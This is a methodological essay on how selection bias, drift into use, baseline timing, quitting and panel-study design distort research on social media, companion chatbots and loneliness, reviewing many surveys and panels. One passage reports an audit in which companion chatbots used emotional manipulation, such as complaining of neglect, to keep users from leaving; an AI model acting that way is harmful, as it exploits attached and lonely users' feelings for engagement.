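Later studies of social media supported each hypothesis. Pouwels, Valkenburg and colleagues (2021), in *Some socially poor but also some socially rich adolescents feel closer*, tried to settle the question by surveying 383 Dutch teenagers six times a day for three weeks and then every fortnight. About 25% of those who were lonely or had little support from friends felt closer to their friends after using social media, compared with 12% of those who were better off socially. This favours compensation, but about three-quarters of the lonelier group had no such gain. Only 1% to 6% of teenagers felt closer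 in both the short and the longer term.

In the same data, the correlation between teenagers' loneliness and how often they used social media with friends was −0.01, so leaving out loneliness would cause almost no bias. But social media was already an ordinary part of the day for these teenagers, who had used it with friends in the hour before 41% of the surveys. The data cannot show who had joined first.

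### Who uses chatbots for company

Most surveys of chatbot users fit the part of the compensation hypothesis about who joins. *Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt of 1,599 students at 15 Danish high schools. Of these, 234 (14.6%) reported a "friend-like" conversation with a chatbot in the past month. The researchers read the students' descriptions and found that most of these conversations were about schoolwork and other practical matters. Only 39 students (2.4%) had used a chatbot for company or emotional support.

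Those 39 were lonelier and felt less supported than both students who didn't use chatbots and those who used them for practical purposes. They tended to start a conversation when they were lonely, in a bad mood or wanted to confide in someone. The group is small, and Herbener warns that students with a particular interest in chatbots may have been more willing to take part. If the researchers had relied on the first question alone, five out of six "users" would have been people with practical questions. If such people are no lonelier than anyone else, the difference in loneliness between users and non-users would have shrunk to about a sixth of its size.

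*Individual and well-being factors associated with social chatbot usage* (Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) analysed the autumn 2023 survey of 5,663 adults in six European countries. The survey asked about "chatbot friends" such as Replika, and between 9% (Ireland) and 18% (Italy) of respondents used one. Users were younger and more distressed than non-users in all six countries, and lonelier in four.

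Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists observe "striking" link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress* that how often people met friends, relatives or colleagues in person had no link with chatbot use in any of the countries. If that is right, users are people who feel lonely rather than people who see nobody, and controlling for how often respondents met their friends would leave most of the selection bias in place. But the regressions may have held loneliness constant, in which case the result shows only that contact does not help predict chatbot use once loneliness is accounted for. However, Bükow (2025) reports in *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* that, in a survey of nearly 3,300 German adults, people who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life were more withdrawn as well as lonelier, particularly men and the young.

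The Gallup survey suggests that few companion users are friendless. Gault reports that about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship and 33% used AI as a companion. Even if everyone in the remaining 7% was a companion user, roughly four in five companion users would still have had a strong friendship offline. Young people with online-only friends were more likely than others to use AI for company, which could mean that they had few friends nearby or simply liked socialising through a screen.

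*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) found a very different kind of user in a November 2025 survey of 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries. Respondents reported whether they had used chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support, including managing stress and personal reflection. Users were mostly 25 to 44 and well educated. They were more likely than non-users to be married or partnered, less likely to be single or widowed, and placed themselves higher on the social ladder. Only 17.6% of users mentioned companionship to combat loneliness, while 44.9% said they were experimenting out of curiosity.

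I would not put much weight on the comparison of users with non-users, even though it looks like good evidence against the idea that lonely people are the ones who adopt chatbots.

The researchers recorded people's demographics but not how lonely or happy non-users were, and being married or working as a manager doesn't rule out loneliness. The sampling is also a problem. The paper gives a quota of 200 people per country, but the sample averages about 660 per country. Users made up 28.9% of the sample, or roughly 1,340 people, which is close to 200 users in each of the seven countries. The most likely explanation is that recruitment in each country continued until about 200 *users* had answered. Non-users would then come disproportionately from France, Germany and the Netherlands, where only about one person in five was a user.

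If so, the pooled comparison mixes differences between users and non-users with differences between countries. British and American participants were younger, better educated and more often married than the rest. Within the United States, non-users were more likely than users to be married and less likely to have low status. The gaps in age, education and status were widest within Britain, so differences between countries don't explain the whole pattern. But the models that separate country from demographics predict how favourably users regard chatbots, not who becomes a user.

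Differing definitions of use probably explain much of the remaining conflict. Asking about a "chatbot friend" identifies a fairly small and distressed group, while asking about emotional support in general also includes people who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an interview. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, cite a nationally representative American survey in which about 25% of AI users had turned to it for emotional support. They describe the habit as widespread, with lonely people overrepresented. Selection on loneliness makes chatbots look harmful in the narrow group, but high status and education could make them look beneficial in the broad one. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger.

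### Joining with friends and joining alone

A social network is of little use to someone who knows nobody on it. Older adults use Facebook largely to keep up with family and friends, according to *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness*, so those with fewer contacts have less reason to join. People joined because their friends had, and when Facebook reached an American campus, many students joined at about the same time.

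Companion chatbots involve no other humans, as Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky (2026) point out in *Human 2.0?*. Someone can install Replika without telling anyone, and people with no friends can use it and may do so for that reason. Folk and Dunn's year-long panel study, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, found that loneliness preceded social use of chatbots. So people who were already lonely were probably less likely to use early social networks, which made those networks look better for wellbeing than they were, but are probably more likely to use companion chatbots.

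When friends join a social network together, they also affect those who don't join. If a student's friends start organising parties on Facebook, she may be worse off for not having an account, and researchers who compare users with non-users will count her loss as a benefit of Facebook. Chatbots should cause less of this bias. A man whose best friend now confides in ChatGPT may miss their conversations, but he won't be left out of social events because he doesn't use it himself.

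Using chatbots for companionship is also less common than social network use, which became nearly universal among students and teenagers in rich countries. A minority of Gallup's young respondents and of American adults online use chatbots this way, although looser definitions give higher figures. In an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 Europeans aged 11 to 25, nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026).

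Selection can bias a comparison of users with non-users even when almost everybody has joined. The bias is *g* multiplied by the difference in prior loneliness between the two groups, and that difference can be large when either group is small. Suppose that loneliness follows a bell curve and that only the loneliest 10% of people take up a chatbot. Users will then be about 1.95 SD lonelier than non-users. If everyone except the loneliest 10% joins a network, the difference is just as large, but the non-users are lonelier. Real adoption depends on many other things, so the actual differences are much smaller, but it's still the smaller group that is unusual, which means the users of chatbots and the few non-users of mature social networks.

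Pouwels and colleagues' near-zero correlation between social media use and loneliness suggests that researchers could avoid relying on unusual non-users by comparing heavy with light users. Chatbot researchers can do this too, but only within a group that is already unusual and is changing. If companionship use spreads from a few per cent of students to a third, the new users will probably be less lonely than the early ones, so an estimate of selection from 2023 may not hold for 2026.

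### Drifting into companionship

People usually know when they opened a Facebook account, and Facebook records the date, but using a chatbot for companionship often has no clear start date. Shi and colleagues argue that emotional support tends to emerge from practical tasks. A worker asks for help with a tense email and ends up complaining about a colleague, or someone drafts an apology to a partner and admits to feeling guilty. The chatbot responds warmly, and the person comes back with something more personal. Shi and colleagues compare this to friendships at work, and cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, which found that many members had not been looking for one at first.

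Members of that community all completed the drift, so their accounts can't show how often it happens. In the Elon University poll, which covers a wider population, 66% of people who used AI daily had used it for social or emotional purposes, compared with 49% of those who used it a few times a week. Drift would produce this pattern, but so would people coming for comfort and becoming daily users as a result.

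Shi and colleagues' most direct evidence is a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those told to discuss personal matters, the preference for talking to a human about them fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topic, the preference for a human fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics.

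These results support the second half of the argument, that personal conversations make people want more of them, at least when researchers ask about preferences. They support the first half less. The non-personal group came closest to ordinary practical use, and it barely changed. But its members had instructions to stay on impersonal subjects, so they had little chance to drift into personal ones.

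Gradual drift into companion use makes it hard to compare people before and after they started. A woman might begin using ChatGPT for emails in 2023, mention her difficult boss in 2024 and think of the chatbot as company by 2025. A baseline survey in 2025 would come after some of the effect had happened. The study will underestimate the effect if it builds up steadily, and could miss a benefit that comes early and record its fading as harm. There is some reason to expect an early benefit that fades, since Vannoy and colleagues describe a week-long experiment in which relief from loneliness was greatest after the first day and then diminished.

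Asking people when they started doesn't fully solve this, because they may well date their start from the first conversation that mattered to them, which quite possibly happened when they were having a bad night.

Drift also changes who the users are. People who drift into companionship from practical use must already use AI a lot, and in the American depression survey, daily users were richer and better educated than others. Selection through drift could therefore offset some of the selection through loneliness. The size of this offset depends on the share of companion users who arrived by each route, which none of these surveys measured.

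### Starting at a low point

In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter reported that people's earnings tended to fall in the year before they entered American job training programmes, a pattern economists call Ashenfelter's dip. Many had just had a run of bad luck, and their earnings would have partly recovered without any training. Comparing earnings before and after the programme therefore counts that recovery as an effect of the training.

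The same thing could happen with companion chatbots. Imagine a woman who is usually 0.5 SD lonelier than average. After a break-up, that rises to 1.2 SD and she downloads Replika. Without it, she would have been back at 0.5 SD six months later. If the chatbot has no effect, a before-and-after study shows an improvement of 0.7 SD. If she spends her evenings with Replika instead of friends and her loneliness falls only to 0.7 SD, the study still shows an improvement of 0.5 SD, although the chatbot has left her lonelier than she would have been.

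Hughes and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.73 between people's loneliness scores a year apart, which gives a rough idea of how much lonely people improve without help. A group that scores 1 SD above average will typically score about 0.73 SD above it a year later, an improvement of 0.27 SD. This estimate applies to people whom researchers select for their high scores, and part of the improvement is measurement noise that doesn't recur. People who download an app on their own will recover less than this if their loneliness is long-standing, and more if they download it when they are lonelier than usual.

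The direction of the bias depends on when researchers take the baseline. If they survey the woman a month before the break-up and again a month after it, they will find that she took up a chatbot and became lonelier. A one-off survey during the bad patch would also make the chatbot look harmful. The chatbot looks helpful only if the baseline falls near her loneliest point. The same people can therefore report feeling better after they started using a chatbot and appear in surveys as lonelier than non-users, even if the chatbot had no effect.

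It is uncertain how many people start using chatbots at a low point, because most of the evidence is about when people open a conversation rather than when they first take up a chatbot. The Danish students who used chatbots for support turned to them when lonely or in a bad mood. Most children in a Common Sense Media survey said they used chatbots when stressed, lonely or anxious as well as for homework, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). In interviews for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, people repeatedly said they turned to chatbots when alone, often late at night or during insomnia.

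This shows that the dip matters over an evening. Someone who opens the app at her worst moment will probably feel better an hour later whatever she does, so asking users whether a chat helped will exaggerate the benefit. The case is weaker over months, because people who start out of curiosity, or after using chatbots for work, may not be at a low point.

Early Facebook users were probably less exposed to this problem, since many joined when their friends did or when the site reached their college. But a student who joined in her first weeks away from home may have been unusually lonely, and would have made friends by the spring with or without Facebook.

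### People who quit

Surveys of current users leave out everyone who has stopped, and many people may have stopped using companion chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, in which 72% had tried an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. A study restricted to those who used one at least a few times a month would miss 28% of the teenagers who had tried one, and a study of daily users would miss 82%. Some of the teenagers left out still use a companion occasionally, and others tried one once and lost interest.

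To see how much this can distort the results, suppose that 100 people, all with a life satisfaction of 6.0, take up a chatbot. It lowers satisfaction by one point for 20 of them, makes no difference to 50 and raises it by one point for 30. The true average effect is +0.10. A researcher who surveys only the remaining users, and compares them with similar people at 6.0 who never started, would find the following:

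| Who has quit | Users left | Their average satisfaction | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 6.10 | +0.10 |
| The 20 it harmed | 80 | 6.38 | +0.38 |
| The 50 it made no difference to | 50 | 6.20 | +0.20 |
| The 30 it helped | 70 | 5.71 | −0.29 |

When unaffected users get bored and leave, the apparent effect doubles. The doubled figure is a fair estimate for people who keep using the product but too high for everyone who tries it. The last row is the most troubling for a product meant to relieve loneliness, because people may stop using it once they feel better.

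There are reasons to expect each kind of quitting, but no good data on how common each is. Harmed users may be slower to leave than expected. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, for instance by having the companion complain of neglect. In an experiment with members of the general public, these tactics kept people chatting for longer. It is plausible, but not established, that the tactics work best on the most attached users and that those users are also the worst off. If both are true, surveys of current users will make chatbots look more harmful than they are for the average person who tries them.

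Facebook users had a different reason to stay, since leaving meant losing touch with friends. Even people the site made unhappy might therefore keep their accounts and remain available to researchers. Quitting a chatbot such as Replika doesn't end contact with friends, so missing the people who quit is probably a bigger problem in chatbot surveys than it was in surveys of social networks.

Survey wording can reduce the loss. The Danish researchers asked about the past month, and the Guangzhou researchers asked about the past three months. The poll behind *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) asked about the past six months, which would include someone who stopped in the spring. A longer window also mixes former users with current ones, so it is best to ask whether people have ever used a chatbot for company, whether they still do, and why they stopped if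 they did.

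## Panel studies of social media use

A panel study measures the same people at two or more times, so researchers can ask whether a teenager is less satisfied with life in the years when she uses social media more than she usually does. A cross-sectional survey can only compare her with other teenagers, who differ from her in many other ways.

### Subtracting each person's average

The basic method is fixed-effects regression. Suppose that the wellbeing of person *i* at time *t* is

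wellbeing(*i*, *t*) = *b* × use(*i*, *t*) + *a*(*i*) + noise(*i*, *t*)

Here *b* is the effect of use, as before. The new term, *a*(*i*), stands for everything that affects this person's wellbeing and stays the same throughout the study, such as temperament, genes and upbringing. Nobody has to measure it or even know what it contains. Because *a*(*i*) never changes, it is part of each of the person's scores and, in full, part of their average. Subtracting the average from each score therefore removes it:

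wellbeing(*i*, *t*) − own average = *b* × [use(*i*, *t*) − own average] + remaining noise

For two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, each extra daily hour of social media lowers satisfaction by 0.2 points. Anna is more cheerful, so with no social media she would score 8.2 and Ben would score 6.8.

| | Hours a day | Life satisfaction | Hours minus own average | Satisfaction minus own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
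| Anna, wave 1 | 1 | 8.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Anna, wave 2 | 2 | 7.8 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Ben, wave 1 | 4 | 6.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Ben, wave 2 | 3 | 6.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

A researcher who surveyed them only in wave 1 would find that Ben spends three hours more on social media and scores two points lower, a difference of −0.67 points per hour. Wave 2 alone would give −1.6, and a regression on all four rows would give −0.76. The last two columns give the right answer, −0.2, because each person scores 0.1 points below their own average when they spend half an hour more than their own average on social media.

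But someone who spends two hours a day on Instagram in every wave never deviates from his own average, so he contributes nothing to the estimate, however unhappy Instagram makes him. The method also doesn't establish whether use affects wellbeing or wellbeing affects use. Marttila, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness*, point out that ordinary fixed-effects regression is unreliable when past wellbeing affects later use. If a miserable year leads Anna to use Instagram more the next year, when she would have recovered anyway, her use and her satisfaction rise together, and the regression counts her recovery as an effect of Instagram.

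### The cross-lagged model and its random intercept

To find out which comes first, psychologists long relied on the cross-lagged panel model, which consists of two regressions:

wellbeing this year = *p* × wellbeing last year + *c* × use last year + noise

use this year = *q* × use last year + *d* × wellbeing last year + noise

The cross-lagged paths are *c*, from earlier use to later wellbeing, and *d*, from earlier wellbeing to later use. If *c* is clearly negative and *d* is near zero, it seems natural to conclude that use lowers wellbeing, rather than that low wellbeing increases use.

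Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* why this conclusion can be wrong. Controlling for last year's wellbeing does not fully control for a person's usual wellbeing, because last year's level also reflects temporary variation. Suppose that social media use and wellbeing have no effect on each other, that stable differences between people make up 70% of the variation in each, with the rest temporary, and that people's stable levels of use and wellbeing correlate at −0.3. Heavy users then tend to have lower usual wellbeing, so last year's use helps predict this year's wellbeing even after controlling for last year's wellbeing. In the regression, *c* comes out at about −0.07, as does *d*. Common benchmarks for such paths class 0.03 as small, 0.07 as medium and 0.12 as large, so the results would suggest a medium effect in both directions where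 there is none.

Hamaker and colleagues added a random intercept, which represents each person's stable level, estimated from all the waves. The model splits each score into that stable level and a temporary departure from it, then estimates the cross-lagged paths only between the departures. It needs at least three waves. In the example, *c* and *d* would now be zero, and the −0.3 would appear as a correlation between stable levels.

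*The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) reports that some researchers still defend the older model, arguing that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences, which the random intercept removes. This is a fair point about social media. If a girl joined Instagram at ten and has been slightly unhappier ever since, a study that starts when she is twelve will treat the harm as part of her usual level of happiness. But the older model can't recover that harm either, because it can't distinguish her from a girl who was always unhappy.

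### The Internet Paradox

Unlike most later panels, the HomeNet project in Pittsburgh had a baseline from before use began. In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut and his colleagues gave families computers and internet connections. They surveyed family members just before they went online and again in May 1997, and used software to record how long each person spent online. *Internet paradox* (1998) reported that, among 169 people in 73 households, those who used the internet more had shrinking social circles, talked less with their families, and became lonelier, more stressed and more depressed.

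Every family had internet access, so the researchers compared people who chose to use it more with people who chose to use it less. They controlled for each person's earlier score, which amounts to one half of a cross-lagged model without a random intercept. Some of the apparent harm could therefore reflect stable differences between heavy and light users.

*Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001), the follow-up in which most of the harm faded, added a third survey in February 1998 and analysed everyone who had completed at least two of the three. Over the longer period, heavier use was no longer linked to smaller social circles or less family conversation, though it was still linked to more stress. Depressive symptoms rose with use in the first period but fell with use in the second. Loneliness also rose with use in the first period, but the two were not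 linked in the second.

The change is hard to interpret. The number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so participants could reach many more of the people they knew online. The participants had also become more experienced users. Kiesler and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who follow only one group of people cannot separate a change in the internet from a change in its users. The original finding may also have been partly wrong, since a study of 169 people can easily overstate an effect.

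The same researchers tried to make their later study of computer and television buyers an experiment. They offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and gave the other half $225. Within six months, 84% of the group given money had gone online, compared with 94% of the group offered free service. Because the gap was only 10 percentage points, any average difference between the groups would be a tenth of the effect of having the internet. The researchers abandoned the comparison and analysed everyone as a panel.

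In this panel, heavier users gained more in local social circles (0.12 SD per SD of use), face-to-face contact (0.09) and positive mood (0.14). But the researchers related each outcome to the use people reported in the same survey, so reverse causation is possible. They had also switched from logged to self-reported use for this sample. This switch cannot explain why the harm faded among the original families, but it makes the positive results harder to compare with the earlier ones.

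### Five texts a day

Kross, Verduyn and colleagues shortened the interval between surveys from months to hours in *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults* (2013). They recruited 82 people, mostly of student age, with flyers around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and texted them five times a day for two weeks. Each text linked to questions about how they felt at that moment, how worried and lonely they were, and how much they had used Facebook and talked to people directly since the last text. Participants answered on scales from 0 to 100, and the analysis covered 4,589 sets of answers.

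The more people had used Facebook since the previous text, the worse they felt, controlling for how they had felt then. The coefficient was 0.08, so someone who moved from no use to the top of the scale would feel 8 points worse out of 100. Holding direct contact constant as well reduced the coefficient to 0.05. Direct contact was associated with better mood.

To test for reverse causation, Kross and colleagues checked whether mood at one text-message survey predicted Facebook use before the next. It did not, but people used Facebook more after they had felt lonely. Controlling for earlier loneliness did not change the link between Facebook use and mood.

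These checks are good, but they can't rule out the effects of events between two texts. A student might feel fine at noon, quarrel with her flatmate at one, scroll through Facebook at two and answer the next text at half past two. Her mood at noon doesn't reflect the quarrel, so her later bad mood looks like an effect of Facebook. The texts also asked about mood first and Facebook last, and someone in a bad mood might remember spending more time on Facebook than they did.

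Participants also rated their life satisfaction at the start and end of the two weeks. Among those with the same starting score, people who used Facebook more tended to have lower satisfaction at the end (−0.12 SD per SD of use). The word "declines" in the title is easy to misread, because average satisfaction rose slightly, from 4.96 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale. The result compares people with each other, so heavy users could have ended less satisfied than light users without becoming less satisfied than they were at the start.

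### Yearly panels of adults

Most of this literature relies on self-reports, a weakness that *Association of Facebook Use With Compromised Well-Being* (Shakya and Christakis, 2017) partly avoids. The study used three yearly waves, from 2013 to 2015, of a Gallup panel with 5,208 American adults, some of whom also gave the researchers access to their Facebook data (Nextgov, *Facebook Can’t Escape Mounting Evidence It’s Making People Miserable*, 2017). According to the researchers' summary, quoted in *The More You Use Facebook, the Worse You Feel* (Clark, 2017), liking other people's posts and clicking on links both predicted lower life satisfaction and worse mental and physical health later. One standard deviation more of such activity was associated with mental health that was 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations worse.

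Click counts don't depend on memory, but they miss people who scroll without clicking. People who let researchers into their accounts may also be unusual. More seriously, the analysis related Facebook activity in one wave to wellbeing in the next without separating people's usual levels from their departures from those levels. The invented example above, in which social media has no effect on wellbeing, gives −0.07, in the middle of the reported range. Stable differences between people could therefore produce the finding on their own, though the example doesn't prove that they did.

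Another yearly panel of adults points towards reverse causation. In *Examination of the temporal sequence between social media use and well-being*, an extra hour of use predicted life satisfaction only 0.002 points lower a year later, while an extra point of satisfaction predicted about seven and a half minutes less use a day. The researchers conclude that the path from satisfaction to use is stronger. The two coefficients are in different units, so comparing them directly means little. The paths would be equally strong if the standard deviation of use, in hours, were about eight times that of satisfaction, in points. That is implausible for hours per day, so the conclusion probably holds, although both paths are small.

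### Yearly panels of teenagers

*Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) applied the random-intercept model to eight yearly waves of a British household survey, with 12,672 participants aged 10 to 15. It used the specification-curve approach from the cross-sectional dispute to run 2,268 versions of the analysis. Adolescents who generally used social media more were less satisfied with their lives, with a median correlation of −0.13. Within the same adolescent, the median path from use to satisfaction a year later was −0.05, and from satisfaction to later use −0.02.

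Most of the association between people therefore did not appear within individuals over time. Even these small effects can sound larger than they are, because they are measured in standard deviations of a person's departures from her own average, which are smaller than the standard deviations between people. In a panel of Finnish adults that Marttila and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation of loneliness was 1.49 points between people and 0.74 within them.

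For girls, the preferred models gave small negative paths from social media use to nearly every kind of satisfaction except satisfaction with appearance (−0.04 to −0.09). That exception is surprising because much of the public worry about Instagram concerns looks. The paths from satisfaction to less use were at least as large (−0.07 to −0.11). Boys showed fewer significant paths, but the confidence intervals for boys and girls overlapped, and Orben and colleagues warn against concluding that only girls are affected. The survey asked about chatting with friends on sites such as Bebo and Myspace, which differs from watching TikTok alone.

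More recent panels cover the TikTok period. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which recruited 11,876 American children aged 9 and 10 and followed them every year. Over the four waves, average use rose from about 7 minutes a day to 73. The children reported their own use, and a parent or other caregiver rated their depressive symptoms.

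The older cross-lagged model fitted these data poorly, and adding a random intercept greatly improved the fit. Use above a child's own average predicted more depressive symptoms a year later, both from the first follow-up year to the second (0.07) and from the second to the third (0.09). Use in the baseline year, when hardly any of the children used social media, did not significantly predict symptoms a year later. Symptoms did not predict later use in any interval. Children's usual levels of use and of symptoms were not correlated, so in this cohort the link appears only within people, almost the reverse of what Orben and colleagues found.

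Nagata and colleagues describe both paths as medium-sized, using benchmarks meant for standardised coefficients. But their coefficients may not be standardised. With about 10,000 children, a standardised coefficient should have a margin of error of roughly 0.02, whereas the published margins are about 0.05 for the paths from use to symptoms and 0.01 for the paths from symptoms to use. Margins would differ this much if the coefficients were in the variables' own units and symptom scores varied over a wider range than the transformed hours. In that case, a rough conversion puts the two paths at about 0.03 and 0.04, which are small by the same benchmarks.

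*How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) analysed the largest of the new panels, #BeeWell, which surveyed pupils in Greater Manchester in the autumns of 2021, 2022 and 2023. The 25,629 participants were 12 or 13 at the start and rated their own "internalising" symptoms, which are problems such as worry and low mood. Pupils with higher usual levels of social media use also had more symptoms (a correlation of 0.27 for girls and 0.12 for boys). But when pupils used social media more than they usually did, this did not predict more symptoms a year later for either sex, and symptoms did not predict later use. Separating chatting and posting from scrolling changed little, except that boys who scrolled more than usual in the first year had slightly fewer symptoms in the second.

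| Panel | Gap between measurements | From use to later wellbeing | From wellbeing to later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kross and colleagues | A few hours | Worse mood | More use after loneliness, no link with mood |
| *Examination of the temporal sequence between social media use and well-being* | One year | Very slightly lower satisfaction | Slightly less use after higher satisfaction |
| Orben and colleagues | One year | Slightly lower satisfaction | Slightly less use after higher satisfaction, mainly in girls |
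| Nagata and colleagues | One year | More symptoms in two of three intervals | No link |
| Cheng and colleagues | One year | No link | No link |

The American and Manchester estimates are closer than the researchers' opposite conclusions suggest. For girls in Manchester, the confidence interval extends to a harmful path of about 0.04, which is also the approximate size of the larger American path after the rough conversion. The Manchester sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because it includes pupils who answered only once and whose responses therefore can't show change.

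The studies differ in other ways that could affect their results. The American children were about three years younger at the start, and many were using social media for the first time. The studies also differed in who rated the symptoms. When teenagers report both their use and their feelings, a bad day can affect both answers. A parent's rating avoids this problem but may miss unhappiness that a child hides. Other panels don't resolve the question. Nagata and colleagues cite an Australian study that found no lagged links in either direction, and a Dutch one in which "problematic" use, but not the amount of use, predicted worse mental health a year later.

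### Events that change both use and mood

Fixed effects and random intercepts control for whatever is constant about a person, but not for events such as a break-up, a change of school or a parent's illness, which could make a teenager both unhappy and more inclined to lie in bed with her phone. The formula for omitted-variable bias still applies, except that *r* is now the correlation between changes in use and the event. Suppose social media has no effect, and in wave 2 Anna loses her best friend, spends an extra hour a day online and drops half a point in life satisfaction. The estimated effect from her data alone would be −0.5 points per hour.

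Comparing people with themselves can even increase this bias. Much of the difference between Anna's and Ben's use comes from habit and taste, which the subtraction removes. The remaining variation comes from things that changed. Some changes, such as a new phone, are harmless for the analysis, but many tend to affect mood as well.

The pandemic was an event of this kind, and it began partway through a wave of the ABCD Study. The study recruited over two years, so its second yearly follow-up ran from late 2018 to late 2020. Some children answered before schools closed and others after months at home, when both screen time and unhappiness may well have been higher. Researchers can allow each wave its own average, but that removes most of the distortion only if the event affected everyone between the same two waves. The Manchester survey began in autumn 2021 and largely avoided this problem.

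Researchers can measure some events and control for them. Marttila and colleagues surveyed 753 Finnish adults every six months for three years about loneliness and "problematic" internet use, meaning poorly controlled use that causes distress. People were lonelier than usual when their internet use was more problematic than usual, and controlling for stress and general mental health changed this result only slightly. But the researchers say that job loss, divorce and illness could still explain the link.

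### Intervals that are too long or too short

The Finnish panel also shows how much results depend on when researchers measure. Within the same wave, 1 SD more problematic use was associated with 0.14 SD more loneliness, but neither predicted the other six or twelve months later. Marttila and colleagues borrow a comparison with aspirin, which does nothing within minutes, works after a few hours and has little effect by the next day, so a researcher who measured headaches once a day would wrongly conclude that it didn't work.

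The paper describes the same-wave link between problematic use and loneliness as reciprocal, which goes further than the evidence. One set of models was specified with problematic use affecting loneliness within a wave, and the other with loneliness affecting problematic use. A single correlation can produce a positive coefficient in both, whichever way the influence runs.

The Manchester data contain a similar same-wave link. In the first autumn, girls who used social media more than their own average also had more symptoms than their own average (a correlation of 0.20), but the correlation had fallen to 0.04 by the third autumn. The link could arise because social media use quickly affects mood, because mood quickly affects social media use, or because other events change both.

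A short-lived effect shows up only faintly in yearly data. Suppose that using social media 1 SD more than usual lowers current wellbeing by 0.10 SD and that this wears off within days. It will show up in yearly surveys only because some people who used more than usual last year still do. In the ABCD cohort, the carry-over in use from one year to the next was between 0.21 and 0.35. With a carry-over of 0.3, the path from last year's use to this year's wellbeing would be −0.03, less than a third of the real effect. A null result from a yearly panel is therefore only weak evidence against effects that last days or weeks.

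Short intervals, by contrast, can miss slow effects. If Facebook harms people by gradually replacing their friendships, two weeks of text-message surveys won't detect it. The length of a study can also change its conclusions. In *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, the same families looked harmed by internet use after a year or so and mostly unharmed later.

Studies with much longer gaps between measurements have found larger associations. *Recreational Screen Use and Internalizing Problems from Preadolescence to Young Adulthood*, a study of twins, found that heavy users of interactive screen activities at 15 had symptom scores 0.15 to 0.30 SD higher at 18 than light users. Those figures come from comparing different people, but the researchers also compared twins with each other. This controls for their shared upbringing and some or all of their genetic differences, but not for a friendship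 or an illness that only one twin had.

### Errors in measured use

Random error in reported hours shrinks the estimated effect more once stable differences between people are removed. If, for example, 60% of the variation in reported use comes from lasting differences between people, 20% from real changes and 20% from random error, then the error shrinks the estimated effect in a one-off survey by a fifth. Subtracting each person's average removes the 60% and leaves equal shares of real change and error, so the estimate shrinks by half. In the Finnish panel, differences between people accounted for 79% of the variation in problematic use, leaving 21% for real change and error combined.

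Error of this size is realistic. Among the computer buyers in the HomeNet research, self-reported use correlated at only 0.55 with the number of logged sessions at one survey and 0.42 at the next. Such error may partly explain why associations within people are smaller than those between people, so the drop from −0.13 to −0.05 in the British data need not come entirely from removing bias.

Not every error gets worse. If Ben always overstates his use by an hour, subtracting his average removes the error, but it doesn't remove errors that change between waves. In the ABCD Study, children chose from categories of time in the first two waves and gave hours and minutes in the last two, so the path from the first follow-up to the second links answers given in different formats. Nagata and colleagues transformed the answers to make them comparable, but a child who rounds up in one format may not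 do so in the other.

Attrition, the loss of participants between waves, causes a related problem. Of the 1,530 Finns who answered the first survey, 753 remained in the six-wave sample. If people stopped answering when their internet use and loneliness rose together, those who stayed would show a weaker link between the two than the full group. If lonely people were just more likely to leave, the within-person estimate for those who stayed could still be sound, because it doesn't compare them with the people who left.

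## Panel studies of chatbot use

The first panel studies of chatbot use appeared in late 2025 and 2026, and the longest so far seem to run for about a year. A year is long enough to study whether loneliness comes before or after chatbot use, but many participants dropped out before the end.

### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Each survey asked participants how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, which covered asking for advice on life decisions as well as regular conversation and companionship. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use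 each time.

People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next. People who had increased their social use tended to feel more isolated four months later. When Folk and Dunn replaced the single question about isolation with a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection.

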